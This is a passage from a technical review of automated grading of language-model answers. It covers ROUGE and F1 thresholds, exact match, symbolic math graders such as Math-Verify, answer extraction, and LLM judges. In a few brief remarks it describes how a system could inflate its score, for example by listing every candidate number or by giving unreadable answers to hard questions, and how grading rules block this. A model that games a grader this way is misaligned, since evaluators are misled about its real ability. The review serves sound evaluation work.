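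The formula for token F1 suggests why. Suppose the reference is a single word that appears once in a response of *m* words. ROUGE-L and token F1 then both equal 2 / (*m* + 1). The response scores above 0.3 only if it has at most five words, so a correct six-word sentence fails. With a threshold of 0.1, it can have up to 18 words. At that threshold, ROUGE-L is close to a containment test for short references, and the human graders in this study also accepted responses that contained the reference. The ranking of the graders changed with the dataset and the model, so 0.1 isn't a safe choice in general.

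Researchers nevertheless use very different thresholds. The same paper surveyed 67 publications on measuring language models' confidence and found ROUGE thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the reference answer is one word, a threshold of 0.7 accepts only that word with nothing added. Of the 61 publications that graded automatically, by whatever method, only 14 checked their grader against human judgments.

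People labeled 3,313 list items for *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists. A language-model judge agreed with their labels on 92.8% of the items (kappa 0.79), and ROUGE with a threshold agreed less often.

String measures are better at ranking systems than at grading individual answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions about local knowledge, systems' average scores on text questions correlated above 0.85 with human judgements for several overlap measures, including ROUGE-L. The same measures were less reliable on individual answers, and the correlations fell sharply on questions about images. A strict measure can still rank systems correctly if it underrates them all by about the same amount. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues it did not, underrating InstructGPT without examples by 59 points and a system with shorter answers by 13.

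### Where string rules remain in use

Strict rules are still common. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tests ways of predicting which of a model's answers are wrong. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the grader standardises the notation and then compares strings. It treats different ways of typesetting the fraction 1/2 as the same answer and compares plain decimals by value, but it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A correct answer of 0.5 would therefore count as an error in both training and testing the predictor. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that the rule may mislabel equivalent forms, but they did not measure how often it does. Symbolic algebra software, the subject of the next section, can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

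Other researchers have given up exact match or added a second measure. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge because numbers, percentages and names can take many equivalent forms. *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, reports token F1 alongside a judge and justifies F1 on the grounds that it gives credit for partial matches. Partial credit makes sense when an answer lists two of three names, but F1 also gives it to a date with the wrong year.

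String rules are worth keeping because they cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time. Anyone with the code can reproduce a score years later, whereas a language-model judge's verdicts may change when its model changes, and a company can withdraw the model. Readers can also see exactly why a string rule made a mistake.

A simple rule is enough to grade some questions. If the answer is a multiple-choice letter or "true" or "false", there is little room for rewording. Integers are nearly as easy. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder convert both answers to numbers, so that 64, 64.0 and 64.00 all match. The grader still has to find the letter or number in the response, and it may need another rule if a model writes "sixty-four".

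Exact match also has the advantage that nearly all its errors are rejections of correct answers. An answer that matches a correct reference is itself correct, unless normalisation has removed a meaningful difference, such as the one between 5 mW and 5 MW. A hybrid grader can therefore keep nearly all of exact match's acceptances and use a second grader only for its rejections. Containment, token F1 and the other fuzzy measures don't offer the same assurance, because they also accept some wrong answers.

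## Rule-based comparison of mathematical answers

Graders for mathematics can use algebra to recognize equivalent answers that string comparison would miss. For example, a program can expand (x − 1)(x + 1) to show that it equals x² − 1. Such a grader is still rule-based, and it normally compares the two answers without using the question.

### How Math-Verify works

Math-Verify is an open-source grader from Hugging Face. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a markup language in which `\frac{1}{2}` produces a fraction. Math-Verify extracts the final answer, converts the LaTeX into a symbolic expression and compares it with the reference answer.

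According to the *Math Verify* documentation, the program first normalises the markup, including units, spacing, purely visual commands and malformed roots or fractions. A parser then applies a grammar, a set of rules for how mathematical symbols combine, and builds an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Percentages, matrices, complex numbers, sets and intervals have special rules.

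Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) includes a response that gives the perimeter of a triangle as "$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$ inches". Suppose the reference answer is 14 + √98. The comparison would go roughly as follows:

1. Extraction takes the expression between the dollar signs, 14 + 7√2, and leaves out the word "inches".
2. The parser turns this into a sum of two terms: the integer 14, and the product of 7 and √2.
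3. The parser does the same with the reference. Because 98 = 49 × 2, SymPy automatically stores √98 as 7√2.
4. The two expressions are now identical, so the grader accepts the answer.

For harder pairs, the grader can subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the result is 0, as with (x − 1)(x + 1) − (x² − 1), the two are equal. It can also evaluate both expressions as decimals, so 0.333333 can match 1/3. Hugging Face lists further pairs that Math-Verify accepts, such as "k = 1" for "1", and the union of {1} and {1, 4} for {1, 4}.

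No program can determine whether two mathematical expressions are equal in every case. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula equals zero everywhere, even if the formula contains only a variable, some standard constants and a few functions such as sine and the exponential. Answers to school and competition problems are rarely that difficult, but simplification can be slow, so graders usually set a time limit.

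Huang and colleagues give an example of a failure in which a trigonometry question asks for an acute angle β. The reference answer is π/4 and the model answers 45°, which is the same angle. If the grader removes the degree sign as it would any other unit, it compares 45 with about 0.785, finds a nonzero difference, and rejects a correct answer. The algebra is right, but removing the degree sign lost the information that made the two answers equal.

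### Recall on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on the responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, in their set of 8,000 labelled responses. The full set has two responses to each of 4,000 questions, drawn equally from four datasets that developers use to train models on mathematics. The graders were Math-Verify, one from VERL (a software framework for reinforcement learning), and one from Alibaba's Qwen team. The VERL grader mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX.

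The table gives each grader's recall on these responses. The last column shows results from a separate test with the same model on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
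| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

On the four mathematics datasets, all three graders had a precision of about 0.99 or higher, so their errors were almost all false negatives.

The paper's headline average recall of 86% is for the VERL grader alone, as is the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1. The two graders that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93% on the same datasets, so parsing removes about half of the false negatives that string comparison leaves.

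Algebraic comparison helps much less with general science, where even the best of the three graders rejected 42% of correct answers. Science answers come in more varied formats, and algebra can't show whether two phrases mean the same thing. The argument for trained verifiers starts from the premise that rules reject many correct answers, and that premise is therefore much stronger for science than for standard mathematics.

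### Why recall falls as models improve

Huang and colleagues also ran Math-Verify on responses from four models. Its recall averaged 0.92 on the two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models. The researchers attribute the difference to complex questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge.

This happens because recall counts only correct responses. For example, a test might have 100 easy questions with whole-number answers and 100 hard ones with long expressions as answers. The grader accepts every correct answer to the easy questions but only 80% of the correct answers to the hard ones, and it never accepts a wrong answer.

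| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 80 | 95 |
| Hard questions solved | 10 | 70 |
| Correct answers accepted | 88 of 90 | 151 of 165 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Correct answers among those rejected | 2 of 112 (2%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |

The grader is the same in both columns, but recall is lower for the stronger model because more of its correct answers are of the kind that the grader handles badly. On these 200 questions, recall would fall no lower than 0.90, the value for a model that solved them all. It could fall further only if the questions also became harder or the model changed how it writes its answers.

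Differences in answer style may also explain part of what Huang and colleagues measured. The two stronger models, unlike the weaker ones, were trained to reason at length, and they may format their answers differently even on easy questions. The study doesn't separate the effect of style from that of difficulty.

The last row of the table changes much more than recall does. An answer that the grader rejects is almost certainly wrong if it came from a weak model, but it may well be correct if it came from a strong one.

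### Correct answers among the rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the share of rejected answers that were correct. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. They graded these with Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader common in reinforcement learning. It reads the final answer from the `\boxed{}` command, which models use to mark it, and recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions.

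Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and xAI's Grok 3 mini, then regraded them, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one that was wrong.

The claim in the paper's abstract that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives" is imprecise, because the percentage is of rejected responses, not all responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the false negatives were roughly 9% of them.

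The false-negative rate defined in the first section has another denominator, the number of correct responses. Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000 responses, the million minus the 226,000. If all of those were correct, there were about 861,000 correct responses, and the rate was 87,000 / 861,000, or about 10%. It would be higher if many responses had no boxed answer, since those were neither accepted nor among the 226,000. A rate of around 10% agrees well with other evidence, including a study cited by Gupta and Joshi in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and accepted no wrong ones.

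The 38.5% is still useful to someone reading through a model's apparent failures, but it depends on the model and the questions as much as on the grader. With a weaker model, the same grader would have rejected more answers that were actually wrong, so the percentage would have been lower.

The researchers sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subclasses and had Grok 3 mini assign the affected problems to them. These are some of their examples.

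| Class | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | `\frac{32}{9}` | `\dfrac{32}{9}` |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1, 2), (3, 4) | {(1, 2), (3, 4)} |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Language was the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. The rate also varied with the source of the problems. More than half of the rejected answers to problems from a collection of Chinese school mathematics were correct.

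Some of these examples are debatable. 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7, and an olympiad marker would probably reject it. The taxonomy also lists 1.3% as a match for 1.27%. Xu and colleagues told the two judge models to accept any answer that was "essentially correct", so some of the 87,000 count as correct only under a lenient definition of equivalence. But they also excluded every response the two models disagreed on, and some of those were probably correct.

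### Testing graders with rewritten references

Both audits rely on language models for their labels. Xin avoids this by rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only changes the size of the fraction. A grader that rejects the rewrite has made an error, so nobody needs to label anything. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

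The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because forms such as sets and intervals were rare in those datasets. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed the meaning, then ran four graders on the rewritten answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two graders were the Math-Verify library with different settings, one looking for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions such as "1/2". The third was a set of string rules from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that compares the strings, then the numerical values, and finally the symbolic expressions.

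Xin reports that the four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. Xin scored each grader only on the forms within its stated scope, so the inputs were not quite "identical", as the paper describes them. The scope of the DeepSeek-Math rules, for example, doesn't include sets or unreduced fractions such as 2/4, and the rules rejected every rewrite of those kinds. Xin reports the excluded results separately, so readers can add them back and compare all four graders on the same 31,266 rewrites.

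| Grader | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math string rules | 95.2% | about 87% |

On the full set, the string rules no longer outperform the cascade, but the range is still wide, at about 45 percentage points. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that reports only that it used Math-Verify therefore omits a setting that can change many verdicts.

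With the LaTeX setting, 93.0% of Math-Verify's false rejections came from extra spaces, line breaks or punctuation. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The cascade rejected no equivalent rewrites, but it crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of them, including all the sets and unreduced fractions.

These percentages are not error rates on real responses, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't estimate the effect on benchmark scores. Doing well on rewrites also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. The rule-based grader that had an F1 of about 12% in Chen and colleagues' test also came from the DeepSeek-Math project.

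### A false positive for large numbers

Some of the rewrites that changed the meaning were off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. Three of the graders rejected all of these. The cascade rejected them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

The cause is the cascade's tolerance for rounding, which works like the 1% rule described earlier but allows a difference of only 0.01% of the reference. For a reference of 5,000, the tolerance is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. For 10,000, it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For a million, the cascade would accept any answer within 100. It accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers overall, but this average is misleading because the rate was either 0% or 100% depending on the size of the number.

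A tolerance like this makes sense for a measurement, but in a counting problem, being off by one is a common mistake and makes the answer wrong. A hybrid grader would not catch these wrongly accepted answers, because it sends only rejected answers to the second grader. One fix would be to require exact equality whenever the question asks for an exact whole number.

### How much better rules would help

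Defenders of rule-based grading can reply that these are ordinary software bugs that developers should fix. Hugging Face's experience with its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, supports this. The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. The old grader required every response to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, which it then parsed with SymPy. This parsing failed on intervals, matrices and even "100%".

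In July 2024, the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a capable model at the time, had scored only 2.72 on this test. SandInTheDunes raised a similar case in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The leaderboard's staff later explained in that discussion that both models had failed to follow the answer format in the prompt's examples.

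In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old grader with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled.

Better rules recovered many correct answers, but much of the gain came from extracting answers rather than comparing them. The DeepSeek models, for instance, gained so much because the old grader couldn't extract their boxed answers. The rescoring also compares one program with another, so it can't show how many correct answers Math-Verify still rejects. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected between 5% and 12% of correct answers on their mathematics datasets, although Hugging Face declared the listed problems "completely fixed".

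Xin's results suggest that simple repairs to how Math-Verify's LaTeX setting handles spaces and punctuation could raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. Users can also change the grader's input. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has an option to wrap both answers in LaTeX markers before passing them to Math-Verify.

Developers tend to fix these tools one case at a time, though. Version 0.8.0 of Math-Verify improved the handling of boxed answers with units or percentages, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. Xin found that version 0.9.0, released in January 2026 according to PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still failed on a trailing full stop.

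Xin's method also favours the case for better rules, because a simple rule produced each rewrite and another can usually undo it. Real responses vary less predictably. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the most common cause of false negatives was language, which mathematical parsers don't handle.

### What a parser can't determine

One problem that Xu and colleagues collected as hard to grade asks whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and a model answered "stopped". Neither answer contains any mathematics to parse, so a grader has to understand the question to see that they match.

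The meaning of notation can also depend on the question. The expression (1, 2) may be a point in the plane or all the numbers between 1 and 2. The string "1,233" may be one number or a list of two solutions, 1 and 233. *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0*, the documentation of the parser that Math-Verify uses, states that the parser supports commas within a number only when the number stands alone. This convention is reasonable, but it can't establish which meaning the answer's writer intended.

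Huang and colleagues give another example, a question about the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon cross. The reference answer is C_n^4, which in some countries means the number of ways to choose 4 objects from *n*. The model wrote this out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the grader rejected it. A parser could easily read C_n^4 as the variable C_n raised to the fourth power, which would be the right reading in a different question.

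Some of the earlier failures are harder to fix with rules than they look. A rule that converts degrees to radians could match 45° to π/4. But if the question asks for the answer in degrees, a model may write just "45", and nothing in that string shows that it is an angle.

Parsing an answer also doesn't determine how precise it must be. Xu and colleagues include a problem about how long two people need to do a job together if they would need 12 and 14 days alone. The reference is 6.46 days. The model gave the exact value, 84/13 (about 6.4615), and Prime Verifier rejected it. The cascade's tolerance would reject it too, because the difference of about 0.0015 is more than twice what it allows for a reference of 6.46. That tolerance is too strict here, even though it is too loose for 10,001. Rounding the model's answer to the reference's two decimal places would fix this case, but only because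 the reference is itself rounded.

More permissive rules can also let in wrong answers. In the taxonomy's example of different symbols, *k* and *n* both stand for an arbitrary whole number, so the choice of letter doesn't matter. A rule that accepted any consistent renaming of variables would correctly accept this match, but it would also accept b² − a when the reference is a² − b. That is a mistake if the question has defined *a* and *b*, for example as the two sides of a rectangle.

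## Finding the final answer in a long response

Extraction, the step in which a grader picks the final answer out of a response, is harder when the response is long. In the VerifyBench test set, responses by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 4,553 tokens (words or parts of words). Li and colleagues note that these responses often contain intermediate results and second thoughts.

Some responses have no final answer because they reach a length limit first. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied this limit for the model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses reached the limit and the model scored 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% reached it and the model scored 93.18%. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and the score was 8.4%. Better extraction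 can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so a surprisingly low score is a reason to first check how many responses reached the limit.

### One response, six methods

In an invented example, a model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 18 boxes of 24 and giving away 57. The reference answer is 375. The model miscalculates 18 × 24 as 422, subtracts 57 and writes "The answer is `\boxed{365}`." It then checks the multiplication, gets 432, and ends with "So there are 375 pencils left, enough for 15 classes of 25."

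The simplest methods use *regular expressions*, which are patterns for searching text. One common pattern takes whatever follows "the answer is". Other rules take the last number in the response or the contents of the last `\boxed{}`.

A language model can also find the final answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a small Qwen2.5 model the reference solution and only the last twenty lines of the response, to avoid confusing it with earlier lines. The model outputs "correct", "wrong" or "not_found". Another option is a model trained only to extract answers, such as xFinder, whose output a program then compares with the reference. Finally, a grader can read the whole response and return a verdict without a separate extraction step.

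| Method | Text it uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "the answer is" | 365 | incorrect |
| Last number | 25 | incorrect |
| Last `\boxed{}` | 365 | incorrect |
| Last twenty lines, read by a model | both totals and the correction | probably correct |
| Trained extractor | probably 375 | probably correct |
| Grader that reads everything | the whole response | probably correct |

These results depend on how the response ends. If the model had put 375 in a second box, the last-box rule would have worked, but a pattern that stops at its first match would still return 365. Without the remark about classes, the last number would have been 375. If the model had followed its correction with a thirty-line list of classes, the last twenty lines would contain neither total, and "Not_found" would fairly describe the excerpt even though the response is correct.

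Extraction can also cause false positives. If the correct answer is 375 and the model boxes 375, then changes its answer to 365 without boxing it, the last-box rule would still mark the response correct.

Better software can't settle which answer to grade in this example. If the prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, a strict examiner could grade the boxed 365. The last sentence replaces that answer, so the model's final answer is 375, but a grader needs a written rule for such cases.

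Many graders try several rules in order. For school mathematics, *SLMJury* (2026) looks first for text after "####", the marker that GSM8K uses for answers, then for the last box, then for phrases such as "final answer is", and finally for the last number. On the pencil response, it would stop at the box and return 365. Trying several rules helps when the model uses an unexpected format, but not when an early rule finds an outdated answer.

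A boxed answer can be cut short if it contains braces of its own. For example, a pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. SLMJury avoids this by counting opening and closing braces.

### How much the rule changes the score

Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K and scored it with three extraction rules, so all the differences in score came from extraction.

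| Rule | Answers marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose search for answer phrases and equals signs | 720 | 54.59% |

The loose search did badly because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The marker rule missed some answers that came later in the response. The last-number rule did best here, but GSM8K suits it because every reference answer is a number, and Verma warns against treating it as the best rule in general. Nobody marked these responses by hand, so the experiment measures how much the rules' results differ, not how many errors each rule makes.

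Gupta and Joshi write that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. They attribute the figure to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), whose tables label the MATH metric "flex" to distinguish it from the ordinary exact match used for GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi don't specify which model or rules produced the 10 points, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of the effect's size. Verma's results suggest it is plausible, since the two better rules differed by 2.5 points and the worst was almost 36 points below the best.

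### A model trained to extract

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained language models solely to extract the final answer from a response. The models take the question, the response, the type of answer and the range of allowed answers, and output the answer or "no valid answer". GPT-4 labelled each of the 26,900 training examples twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled every mathematics example and every other example on which the two labels differed.

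The researchers tested the models on 4,482 human-labeled responses to 11 tasks that were not in the training data. They compared the models with GPT-4 and with the search patterns in three evaluation toolkits. The table gives the percentage of answers each method extracted correctly.

| Extractor | Option letters | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEval patterns | 59.5 | 17.8 | 39.8 |
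| LM Eval Harness patterns | 65.9 | 20.9 | 67.8 |
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

The paper's main comparison is between the smallest xFinder model, at 93.42%, and the best toolkit, OpenCompass, at 74.38%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because OpenCompass's covers only letters and mathematics, while xFinder's also includes short texts and category labels. But xFinder still did better on the two kinds of answer that both handled, by about 17 and 24 points. It also has the advantage of receiving the question and the allowed answers as input, which search patterns usually don't use.

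GPT-4's result indicates that in 2024 a tiny model trained for extraction could beat a much larger general one. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Extraction accuracy understates how often a grader reaches the right verdict. OpenCompass extracted 74.4% of answers correctly, but 88.7% of its verdicts were right. If a response is wrong, the grader can extract the wrong text and still correctly mark it incorrect. At least 56% of OpenCompass's extraction errors did no harm to the verdict:

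(88.7 − 74.4) / (100 − 74.4) ≈ 0.56

This protection weakens as models improve. If a model answered every question correctly, almost every extraction error would be a false negative. A toolkit that seemed adequate for weak models can therefore be less accurate on strong ones. Similarly, the recall of mathematical graders falls when models solve harder questions.

A toolkit can also work well on one model and dataset but badly on others. The patterns in LM Eval Harness gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a score of 80.3% on GSM8K, almost the same as xFinder's 80.2%. OpenCompass gave it 77.0% and UltraEval 2.2%. But in the larger test, LM Eval Harness extracted only 20.9% of the mathematical answers.

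### When training moves the answer

Models differ in where they put their answers, and training can change this, so an extractor can miss a larger share of correct answers from one model than from another. This can change the models' ranking, whereas missing the same share from every model would only lower their scores.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one example, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the trained model's.

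Lyu used several extractors to score the same responses to 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points with the two extractors that read only boxed answers. It was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which also reads answers stated in the text, and 1.0 point with the extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also takes letters from the text. With an extractor from OpenAI's simple-evals, measured accuracy fell by 1.8 points. That extractor looks for a line beginning "Answer:", which Lyu's prompts had not requested.

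Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. By this measure, 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from a change of format. As a check, Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key, which gave a share of 77%.

In a pair of base and trained models with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. A single pair can't show whether model size or training method explains the difference.

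The 82% figure does not estimate how far published results are inflated, because Lyu generated the responses with new prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks for which their developers do not use them. Anyone who has stored the responses can easily repeat the test by scoring them with a second extractor. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's responses, which can reveal the problem before training begins.

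### Grading the whole response

Giving the grader the whole response avoids the risk that an earlier extraction step selects the wrong text. The grader still has to identify the final answer, but it can use the surrounding explanation. For example, a boxed "12" may be ambiguous unless the grader also reads that the model was working in kilometres.

Li and colleagues gave verifiers either the boxed answer or the full response, always with the question and the reference answer. When limited to a short verdict, xVerify-9B-C, the largest of Chen and colleagues' trained verifiers in the test, was 89.07% accurate on boxed answers and 90.96% accurate on full responses. The difference is equivalent to about 75 of the 3,989 responses. With full responses, accuracy rose by 2.0 points in physics and 0.8 in biology, and fell by 0.2 in chemistry.

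This benefit is modest, but full responses may help more when the answer format varies, because the prompt told QwQ-32B to box its final answer, which made extraction unusually easy. However, the annotators considered the context and intermediate steps when they labelled the responses, which favours a verifier that receives the same material. Reading several thousand tokens instead of one expression also takes much more computation.

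*MMLongBench-Doc*, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, originally used GPT-4o to extract a short answer from each response and a program to compare that answer with the reference as a string. As a result, 1358000 did not match 1,358,000. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) replaced both steps with a language-model judge that reads the full response.

The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the expected format, but not the document. It must treat the reference as correct and decide only whether the response means the same thing. These limits keep it from misreading a scanned page or inventing a different correct answer. It also records whether the system declined to answer, because 208 of the 1,071 questions have no answer in the document.

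Zhang's rules say what to do when a response gives several answers or none:

- A list of guesses fails, even if it includes the reference answer.
- When the reference is itself a list, the response fails if it leaves out an item or adds one.
- Declining to answer fails if the document contains the answer.
- If the document doesn't contain the answer, only a clear refusal passes. A response that declines and then offers the nearest available figure fails.

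If the reference is 62, "It is 62, 94 or 156" fails. Otherwise, a system could raise its score by listing every number on the page. The judge would probably accept "Probably 62, although the table is hard to read", because it commits to one value. The rules don't mention this kind of hedge, but they allow any surrounding prose.

Extractors need rules for multiple answers too. xFinder looks for a single answer after the reasoning. If a response contains several candidates and no reasoning, it should output "no valid answer". The grader in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes the last boxed answer and, for questions with whole-number answers, rejects ambiguous multiple answers.

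The new judge fixes the formatting errors, but Zhang doesn't report how often it agrees with people. Zhang keeps the judge model and its settings fixed, and advises others to name the judge with every score, because another judge could give different verdicts. The revision also corrected 106 of the benchmark's entries, so comparing old and new scores wouldn't isolate the effect of replacing extraction.

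### Fixing the form of the answer

Evaluators can instead make extraction easy by telling the model exactly how to answer, such as by using a box, giving a whole number or choosing a letter. This takes almost no effort and often works. In Yu and colleagues' data, the LM Eval Harness patterns extracted 75.0% of mathematical answers when the prompts told models to end with "The answer is" and 20.9% when they did not. The two sets of questions also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

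Requiring the final answer in a box means that some correct answers fail because of their formatting. Yu and colleagues object that such tests should measure knowledge and reasoning, not only whether a model follows instructions. The objection is reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but a company whose software reads the box automatically has good reason to count a missing box as a failure. Reporting the share of responses in the required format separately from the share that are correct would serve both purposes.

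Evaluators must also decide what to do when extraction finds nothing. Most count the response as incorrect. Dropping it instead would let a system improve its score by giving unreadable answers to hard questions, and different systems would be scored on different sets of questions. The choice matters little if failures are rare. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) calculated scores both ways. The number of questions with a readable answer ranged from 695 to 697, and no score changed by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

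Whole-number answers are easy to compare but no easier to find than other answers, because a worked solution contains many other whole numbers. In the pencil example, all six methods searched for a whole number, and three returned the wrong one.

Multiple-choice letters are also easy to compare, but the toolkits extracted only 59.5% to 77.5% of them correctly. Providing options also changes the task, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing at random. According to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), earlier researchers found that models could answer a considerable number of questions from the options alone, and that multiple-choice results agreed poorly with open-ended ones.

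A model may also choose the right option with incomplete knowledge. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) examined questions that models answered correctly in every ordering of the options, and found that the models might still treat some of the other options as partly correct. Yu and colleagues found that models ranked differently on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they had to give the text of an option instead of its letter. Better extraction would not fix these problems, because they come from the multiple-choice format itself. Free-form questions avoid the options, but their scores depend on the judge that grades the answers.

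Some questions don't fit any fixed form, and developers often drop them. Yeo and colleagues started with 462,000 questions collected from the web. They had one model extract a short reference answer for each question and another write two responses, then discarded the question if neither response matched the reference answer. About 115,000 questions remained, a quarter of the total. Some of the discarded questions had no short answer that a rule could check, and some were too hard for the model that wrote the responses.

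For training, this loss may be acceptable. Yeo and colleagues trained models on 30,000 questions from either the full or the filtered set, with either a rule-based grader or a language-model judge. Filtered questions with the rule-based grader gave the best or joint best result on three of four benchmarks. The filtered set was only a quarter of the full collection, but the collection was so large that this was still more than they needed. Dropping questions from a benchmark is more serious, because the score then measures a narrower ability.

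## General language models as true-or-false judges

When an answer is worded in a way that no rule can handle, an evaluator can have a large language model (LLM) grade it instead. Researchers call such a model an "LLM judge." The term covers three arrangements, and their error rates differ so much that general claims about LLM judges are of little use.

### Three kinds of judge

Some judges, such as JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, are trained to score quality. They read a question and a response, and return a score with written feedback.

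Other judges are general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, with no special training for grading. Evaluators can give the judge a reference answer and ask whether the response matches it, or omit the reference and ask whether the response is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the first task *answer matching* and the second *verification*.

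Matching a response to a reference answer is usually easier than verifying it without one. If the question is when the Second World War ended and the reference is 1945, a matcher only has to find the year in the response, while a verifier has to know it. Chandak and colleagues also describe an exception. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, checking the response for a loop is quick, but deciding whether it is the reference network drawn differently can take far longer. A mismatch also wouldn't show that the response is wrong, because a different network with a loop is also correct.

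### Turning a score into a verdict

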